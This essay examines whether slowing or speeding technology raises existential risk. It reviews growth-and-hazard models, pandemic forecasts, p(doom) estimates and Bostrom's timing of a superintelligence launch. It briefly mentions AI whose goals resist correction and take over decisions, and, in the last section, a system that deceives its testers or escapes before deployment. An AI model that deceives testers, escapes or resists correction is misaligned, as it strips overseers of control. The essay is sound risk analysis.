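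The reason is that a constantly shrinking population can do only a limited amount of research. If the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, all the research they ever do adds up to

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

years of work at today's level. In the example above, 100 years of constant effort doubled incomes. With a shrinking population, incomes would approach that same doubling over the whole of the future and never go beyond it.

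MacAskill argues that progress would be glacial if all the world's new technologies came from Switzerland, and that the whole world will eventually be in Switzerland's position as its population shrinks. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, replies that MacAskill overlooks how much the world could gain by educating everyone as well as Switzerland does. The world has about 1,400 researchers per million people, while Switzerland has about 5,500. Raising the rest of the world to that level would roughly quadruple research effort, enough to offset 27 years of falling productivity. Schliesser accepts that this would be a one-time gain. But it would delay stagnation by about a generation, and it would be worth doing anyway.

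Schliesser also objects to using such models to predict the very long run, because small errors grow with time. Jones himself wrote that his results "are not a forecast" and that they could prove wrong if AI took over research, people lived much longer, or groups with many children came to outnumber the rest. The growth of such groups wouldn't automatically restore progress. The Amish, an American religious community, double in number about every 20 years, but they avoid much modern technology and leave school at about fourteen.

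### Is AI raising research output?

In a study of 41.3 million papers, published in Nature in January 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists studied narrowed by about 5 per cent as AI spread, perhaps because AI works best where data are already plentiful.

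The study doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output, because ambitious scientists at well-funded laboratories may be the first to adopt new tools. The papers also go back to 1980, so many involved older kinds of AI than chatbots. If AI mostly makes papers quicker to write, scientists will publish more without making more discoveries.

Experiments would give a clearer answer, but they are hard to run. In 2025 the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 programming tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026 METR reported that newer data suggested a gain in speed, but it couldn't measure the gain reliably, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Also in 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disowned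 a student's widely cited paper that had looked like economists' best evidence from a laboratory. The paper had claimed that AI helped a company's scientists discover 44 per cent more materials.

If AI doubled every researcher's productivity, but productivity then went back to falling by 5 per cent a year, the gain would be gone in about 14 years. To prevent a lasting slowdown, AI would have to keep making researchers more productive or do the research itself. If AI did the research, research effort would depend on the number of chips rather than the number of births, and Jones's argument about population would be much weaker. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that AI might in this way bring thousands of years' worth of progress within a lifetime.

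### How likely is a long stagnation?

In a note to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the chance of stagnation this century at 35 per cent, the most likely of the four futures he considered. By stagnation he meant a slowdown in growth not caused by a global catastrophe. Five members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with good records, put the chance at 5 per cent.

Most of this disagreement comes from different expectations about AI. MacAskill's figures imply about a 33 per cent chance that AI transforms the economy this century, and about a 52 per cent chance of stagnation if it doesn't. Someone who accepted the 52 per cent figure but thought transformative AI was 80 per cent likely would put the overall chance of stagnation at about 10 per cent.

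MacAskill's estimate of how long stagnation would last is also open to doubt. He argues that if stagnation has a 90 per cent chance of lasting two centuries and a 10 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years, the average is more than a thousand years. The arithmetic is correct (180 + 1,000 = 1,180), but 1,000 of those years come from the less likely case. That case requires every society to fail to restart progress for ten thousand years, even though any that succeeded would gain a large advantage over the others.

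### When restriction could become stagnation

Banning a few technologies would barely slow overall progress. If a banned field had supplied one fiftieth of all growth, a growth rate of 2 per cent would fall to 1.96 per cent, and incomes would take about 36 years to double instead of 35. Americans nearly stopped building reactors for decades, but their economy kept growing. The risk of stagnation is therefore a poor argument against banning mirror bacteria or edited embryos.

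A restriction on a tool that researchers use in many fields could have much wider effects. Halving research productivity everywhere would halve growth. Restrictions could also accumulate, as when a ban on one dangerous machine leads to limits on its parts and on the knowledge used to build it.

The greatest risk of permanent stagnation would come from a worldwide authority that could block technology and that nobody could remove. In the fifteenth century, China's rulers ended the country's great ocean voyages, but they had no power to stop Portuguese and Spanish ships. If a world government banned a technology, there would be no outside country to keep developing it. A treaty that expires unless governments renew it would carry much less of this risk.

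AI is the hardest case because it may be useful in almost every kind of research. Some longtermists argue that forgoing advanced AI would mean permanent stagnation. They say that curing ageing, settling other planets and protecting the Earth from every natural disaster may be too difficult for human researchers alone, in which case people would live much as they do now until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed them. Falling birth rates strengthen this argument, since fewer births mean fewer researchers and AI may be the only replacement for them.

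One reply is that nobody knows whether these goals need advanced AI. People developed vaccines, spacecraft and gene editing without it, and they would still have today's AI if more powerful systems were banned. The asteroid is not a reason to hurry either. Humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, and Bostrom infers that they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred years. Working on safety for another fifty years would therefore add very little natural risk, though nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would remain dangerous during that time.

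The argument against stagnation is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause. Bostrom himself doubts that the shortest path to more technology is best, because a society might gain a dangerous ability before it has the wisdom and cooperation to survive it. To avoid both dangers, a government could set out in advance what evidence of safety would end a pause, and keep funding research in other fields until then.

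## Does faster progress make catastrophe less likely?

A pause gives people time to prepare for a dangerous technology, but it also prolongs their exposure to existing dangers. Economists have built models to work out which effect is larger. The most developed is in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs an investment firm. They conclude that even people who care only about humanity's survival should often welcome faster progress. Whether they are right depends on where the risk comes from.

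### Less time at each level

The models start from the hazard rate, written δ, which is the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe if none has happened yet. The chance that humanity survives until year T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(t) dt).

The integral adds up the hazard over time, giving what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "cumulative risk". In the earlier example of a constant 0.1 per cent a year, cumulative risk reaches 1 after a thousand years, so the chance of surviving that long is exp(−1), or 37 per cent. The chance of surviving ten thousand years is almost zero. For humanity to have a long future, the hazard must keep falling towards zero fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite.

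Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Humanity faces a risk of 0.5 per cent a year for 50 years, and then its technology makes it safe. The chance of surviving those 50 years is 78 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years, and the chance of surviving it rises to 88 per cent. If progress stops halfway, the risk stays at 0.5 per cent a year for ever, and the chance of surviving another thousand years is below 1 per cent.

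The same reasoning works for any path. If A is the level of technology and v(A) is the speed at which humanity passes through that level, cumulative risk is

∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA.

Greater speed makes the fraction smaller at every level, whether the hazard there is rising or falling.

Faster progress can lower the total risk and still look like a mistake to people living through it. Suppose humanity faces a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year for 50 years, then 0.5 per cent each year for another 50, and is safe after that. It has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first 50 years and a 70 per cent chance of surviving all 100. At double speed, it gets through both periods in 50 years, with an 84 per cent chance of survival. At that point the faster path looks worse, but the slower path still has its more dangerous 50 years ahead.

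Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply this to a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The hazard might fall for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the spread of biotechnology again. If this cycle repeated enough times, it would probably end in catastrophe.

If no level of technology is safe, humanity is doomed however fast it advances, though the speed still affects how long it survives, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. A society that stopped advancing when the risk was 0.1 per cent a year could expect to last a thousand years, while one that continued until the risk was permanently 1 per cent could expect to last only a hundred. The case for speed therefore assumes that a safe level exists and that people can reach it.

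### Why richer societies might buy more safety

So far nothing in the model gives a reason to expect safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add one by letting society pay for it. Technology sets the most that people could consume, A, and they choose what share of it, x, to actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by monitoring for new diseases, for example, or by banning a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is

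δ = c A^α x^β,

where c is a constant, α measures how much technology adds to the danger, and β measures how much restraint reduces it. They assume that β is greater than both α and 1.

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard doubles if technology doubles and people consume the same share, x, as before. If they instead keep their consumption at its old level and put all the new capacity into safety, x halves and so does the hazard. A richer society can therefore become safer without anyone getting poorer. If β were smaller than α, the hazard would rise even with consumption held constant, and people could survive only by letting their consumption fall towards zero.

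Whether people choose safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but when γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has a ceiling. A poor society accepts new risks because it gains a lot from consuming more. As it grows richer, extra consumption adds less and its people have better lives to lose, so it spends more on protection. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have long debated whether pollution follows it. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) describes the environmental version as one where growth "pays to clean it up".

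In the model, permanent survival is possible only if γ is above 1, even under the best policy. If γ is 1 or below, the desire for more consumption stays too strong for the hazard to fall fast enough. Many estimates put γ between 1 and 2.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation with γ at 1.5, growth of 2 per cent and a hazard today of about 0.1 per cent a year. In it, the hazard rises for about another 25 years and then falls, and humanity's chance of surviving is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in progress today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same calculation, safety measures that halved the hazard for the next 18 years would raise it by about as much.

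The decline is also slow. With these values the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. The "time of perils", the supposedly brief period when humanity can destroy itself but is not yet wise or rich enough to prevent it, would last for centuries.

Slow growth can be as dangerous as no growth. If technology grows in proportion to t^k, where t is time, cumulative risk stays finite in this simulation only if k is greater than 5. If research keeps getting harder and growth falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent in 20 years, k is only 0.4. In this model, that slowdown would eventually make catastrophe certain, even though incomes never stopped rising. The result leaves out safety measures that don't depend on wealth, such as dismantling warheads.

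Some evidence fits the idea that wealth brings caution. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) lists the growing share of research and spending that rich countries devote to health, and a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules. But while people who pay for a heart operation get most of the benefit themselves, a country that pays to prevent a pandemic protects the whole world, including future generations that can't pay it back, so it has a reason to spend too little. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh made this argument in a May lecture (Australian Treasury, 2026). Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output, though they think the true figure is much higher.

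The planner in the growth model has no rivals, so competition further weakens the assumption of good policy. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model AI developers dividing their resources between speed and safety. They find that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technical matters.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also say the result is not an argument against regulating risky technology. In their model, growth saves people largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

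### When each invention is a gamble

Some risks come from trying a new technology rather than from staying at the current level of technology. Suppose each of ten future inventions has a 2 per cent chance of destroying civilisation when first tried. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.98^10, or 82 per cent, whether people try them over ten years or a thousand. Stopping after three raises the chance of survival to 94 per cent, and never starting avoids this risk entirely. Bostrom's urn has this structure, as does an earlier model by the economist Charles Jones, who called it Russian roulette.

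Faster progress may also change how risky each advance is. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly hazard rises with the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, speed does not affect cumulative risk. If ζ is 2, going twice as fast makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so cumulative risk doubles and the chance of survival falls from 82 to 67 per cent. If ζ is one half, doubling the speed raises the chance of survival to 87 per cent.

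In practice, rushed testing raises ζ, because researchers begin the next experiment before they have learned from the last. Shared precautions, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses, lower it, because they cost the same however many laboratories are at work and so cost less in total if the dangerous experiments all happen at once. With good policy of this kind, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration can reduce risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. They admit that their equation exaggerates this effect, since every laboratory also needs its own safety equipment.

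The world has both sorts of risk, which gives progress a best speed. Suppose that at today's pace the dangers people already live with add 0.25 to cumulative risk and haste adds 0.05. If the pace is multiplied by m, and ζ is 2, the total is

0.25 / m + 0.05 m.

| Speed compared with today | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.53 | 59% |
| The same | 0.30 | 74% |
| 2.2 times | 0.22 | 80% |
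| 5 times | 0.30 | 74% |
| 10 times | 0.53 | 59% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern they illustrate is general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the abstract of their December 2025 revision that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between faster growth and safety. Nobody has measured whether the world's current growth is above or below that rate.

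### Safety on its own clock

Acceleration does most harm when the dangers speed up and the protections don't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own argument. Let the hazard be A times x, where x now stands for safety measures that improve with the calendar, whatever happens to technology:

x = (1 + t)^−2.

If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k−2). Cumulative risk is finite when k is below 1 and infinite when k is above 1. So raising k from just below 1 to just above it eliminates humanity's chance of surviving permanently.

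In this example, time is measured in decades and the hazard starts at 10 per cent a decade. If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.2, and humanity has an 82 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If k is 1.5, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 16 per cent, and the chance of surviving ten thousand is near zero.

Treaties, inspectorates and trust between rival governments plausibly take just as long to develop when technology advances faster. But some safety research needs the new technology, either to study or to use as a tool, so delaying the technology delays the research too. The most useful acceleration would apply only to protective work, in line with the principle of differential technology development.

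### Which case fits AI, and which fits pathogens?

The argument for faster progress comes closest to holding for engineered pathogens. Once many people can make them, the danger recurs every year until vaccines, clean air and early detection are good enough, so it is better to get through that period quickly. But the period has only partly begun, since very few novices finished the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Speeding up all of biology would bring on the danger sooner as well as the defences, which helps only if the defences eventually become good enough to end it.

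Superintelligent AI looks more like a gamble, at least when a developer first gives such a system real power. The danger may largely pass if the system shares human goals, but there may be no second attempt if it doesn't. The research and agreements that would improve the odds take time, so faster AI development may leave less time to complete them before that point.

| Danger | Closest case | Effect of general acceleration |
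|---|---|---|
| Pathogens that many people can make | A hazard that lasts as long as the technology stays at that level | Helps if defences overtake attacks; otherwise brings the danger forward |
| Mirror bacteria | A gamble that nobody has to take | None that makes people safer; not building them avoids the risk |
| Criminal use of open-weight AI models | A lasting hazard, since nobody can recall the copies | Helps if defenders gain more than attackers |
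| The first superintelligent AI | A gamble whose odds improve with preparation | Probably harmful if it shortens the preparation |

Delaying superintelligence also leaves the world exposed for longer to engineered pathogens, an exposure that a successful superintelligence might end. If the yearly hazard is 0.1 per cent, a 20-year delay adds about 2 percentage points to cumulative risk. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 5, but not if it lowers it from 3 to 2.

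### Does the danger ever end?

Much of this depends on whether the time of perils is real, which the philosopher David Thorstad doubts. His argument begins with a case where the risk is 20 per cent every century, for ever, and each century humanity survives is worth the same. The expected number of further centuries is 0.8 / 0.2, or four. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that number to five. The gain is only one century because the danger would return in the next, and it would be the same if the constant risk were higher.

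Safety work today has astronomical value only if the risk later becomes tiny and stays there. For humanity to expect to last a million years, the annual risk would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousand times lower than in the simulation above. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept Thorstad's criticism that people have mostly asserted that risk will fall this way without defending the claim strongly.

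Thorstad considered an earlier version of the Kuznets curve, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020, the best argument for the time of perils. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objected that it made the danger depend on consumption, while the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology. Reducing consumption doesn't make it harder to design a virus, for example.

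The 2024 model partly answers this objection, because in it technology itself raises the hazard. But the hazard still falls only because the model assumes that β is greater than α, meaning that spending on safety can lower the hazard faster than technology raises it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose both values for illustration. They have shown that rational people could end the time of perils under certain conditions, but not that those conditions hold.

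Toby Ord, who helped popularise the idea of a time of perils in *The Precipice* (2020), raised a related difficulty in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Suppose life improves every year until humanity ends, and people bring all progress forward by one year. If the end comes on a fixed date, they skip today's standard of living and gain an extra year at the highest one. If the end comes from something people invent, it may also arrive a year earlier, in which case they reach the same final standard but lose a year. Because nobody knows which is true, Ord thinks the general case for advancing progress is weak and people should pay more attention to which kinds of progress they advance.

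Ord's argument and the growth model agree more than they seem to. If a risk comes with reaching a certain level of technology, faster progress only makes it arrive earlier, as in Ord's second case. But faster progress does improve people's chance of getting past a risk that recurs each year until they progress beyond it.

### Is science worth the risk of engineered pandemics?

Matt Clancy, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote his report, used numerical estimates to judge whether a donor should pay to speed up science in general if this also lets terrorists design viruses sooner. He left out the risk from AI itself because companies drive AI, while universities still do most basic biology.

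In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, through higher incomes and better health. He weighs these benefits against the extra deaths science could cause. If there is no danger to civilisation itself, science remains worthwhile as long as the new dangers it creates kill fewer than about 0.15 per cent of people a year, or 12 million. The World Health Organization attributes about 15 million extra deaths to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 together, so science would have to kill more people every year than the pandemic did in an average year of that period before these harms outweighed its benefits.

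Clancy took his probabilities from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which about 170 people debated and revised their forecasts. Half were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, and half were subject experts. The median superforecaster put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period at 0.25 per cent by 2030 and 4 per cent by 2100. The median expert put it at 1.22 per cent by 2030 and 10.25 per cent by 2100.

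Converting all the answers into yearly rates shows what they imply about a time of perils.

| Yearly chance of a pandemic that kills over 1% of people | Until 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, experts | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not engineered, experts | 0.13% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

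The experts' forecast rate of engineered pandemics more than doubles and then falls to a seventh of its peak, which looks like a time of perils. But their rate for non-engineered pandemics also rises and falls, and it is hard to see why natural pandemics should become more likely in 2030. Part of the pattern may come from how people answer questions about different dates. The medians also may not match any one expert's view, and the forecasts date from 2022, before AI models became much better at biology.

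Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters', and 140 times the risk of extinction. Both groups' expected deaths are well below his break-even point, so whether to speed up science depends on the risk of extinction. With the experts' forecasts, faster science does more harm than good in one version of his model if the long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare, and many people would value it far more highly. With the superforecasters' forecasts, which Clancy leans towards, someone would have to place an enormous value on the long-run future to object to faster science.

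A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is some reason to trust a forecaster, but it is weak evidence of how well they can predict events that have never happened. Because the estimates of two informed groups differ by a factor of 140, the model is more useful for finding what their disagreement depends on than for settling it. The model also treats science as a whole, so a donor who can fund vaccine research instead doesn't need to resolve the dispute.

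### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

People might accept some risk of extinction to become much richer. In a 2024 paper on AI, Charles Jones found that the amount depends heavily on the curvature of utility, which is γ in the growth model.

A simple version of his model shows why. In it, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and society can switch it off for good at any time. At first, people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile until they value a year of life at ten times their consumption, when the 1 per cent chance of everyone dying cancels out the 10 per cent gain in consumption.

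How soon people should switch off the AI depends on γ. If γ is 1, they should run it for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and the total risk is about 4 per cent. After that, extra income would improve their lives too little to justify the risk.

Jones found that the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also saves lives, for example by curing cancer. People would then be risking lives to save lives, so it would matter much less that extra consumption brings diminishing pleasure.

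Growiec and Prettner (2026) extend the analysis in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They split p(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable, into four questions. Will AI arrive that can do all valuable work? Will it take over the main decisions? Will its goals be bad for people? If its goals start out good, will they later go wrong and resist correction? Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance gets a p(doom) of 19 per cent. Separating the questions is useful because two people with the same p(doom) may disagree on every answer.

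Growiec and Prettner then compare a world without such AI, growing at 1.75 per cent a year, with one where AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth to 30 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept a 45 per cent risk of extinction if γ is 1, 0.28 per cent if it is 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent if it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 per cent, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.) They conclude that even a small risk justifies heavy spending on safety.

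The two tiny figures depend heavily on where Growiec and Prettner set today's consumption relative to the level at which life is no better than death. Their published thresholds imply that they set it at about 47,000 times that level. When γ is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a ratio of four, based on research into what people pay to avoid danger. Putting that ratio into the same formula gives very different answers.

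| γ | Acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth four years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 11% |

Curvature still affects how much risk a planner accepts, but it no longer makes the difference between a very large risk and almost none. The higher figures shouldn't reassure anyone about AI, because they assume that the alternative is never to build it, when people could wait and build it more safely. They also assume growth of 30 per cent a year that benefits everyone. And at a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for only a twentieth of a year today, so future generations have almost no weight. The advice to spend more on safety holds despite these problems, because a planner willing to accept a 21 per cent risk would still pay a great deal to remove it.

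### When to launch a superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

He considers only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. An immediate launch with a probability p of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

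(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

That compares launching now with never launching. If safety research keeps lowering the risk, a delay may be better than either. In a simplified version of his model, let h be the yearly hazard that a successful launch would remove and s the yearly rate at which research reduces the risk from AI. The best moment to launch comes when that risk has fallen to about

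h / (h + s).

For someone with 40 years to live, h is 2.5 per cent. If s is 10 per cent, they should want a launch once the risk falls to 20 per cent, which takes nine years from a starting risk of 50 per cent. The wait is short both when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk very little.

The answer changes if the aim is humanity's survival, because the hazard that matters is then the yearly chance that everyone dies rather than the chance that one person does. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, the right moment comes when the risk from AI is about 1 per cent, which takes 39 years from the same starting point. An earlier forum post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and warned that selfish actors would accept more. Bostrom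 writes in a preface to the online version of his paper that he had planned to analyse this wider aim too but set it aside, so his 97 per cent threshold is no guide for anyone who thinks future generations count.

Even among people alive today, interests differ. The old and the sick should want an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait. If ordinary medicine began to slow ageing, nearly everyone could wait. People who don't want to live for centuries, or who care more about their grandchildren than about themselves, would accept less risk than the formula suggests.

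Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to get a capable AI system ready for testing quickly and then hold back full deployment for some months or a few years, which was the best plan in many of the cases he tried. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks and months once testing can begin, because researchers can learn only so much about a system that doesn't exist.

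The rule's obvious weakness is that a company with a finished superintelligence and a rival close behind will be under more pressure to deploy it than at any earlier time, and a government might seize it. A system that can deceive its testers or escape could also be dangerous before anyone deploys it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Bostrom's plan would need a lead at least as long as the pause, or an agreement that also binds rivals. He also wants the length of the pause to depend on safety tests, with an early launch if the system keeps passing and a long delay if it keeps failing. He points out that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.
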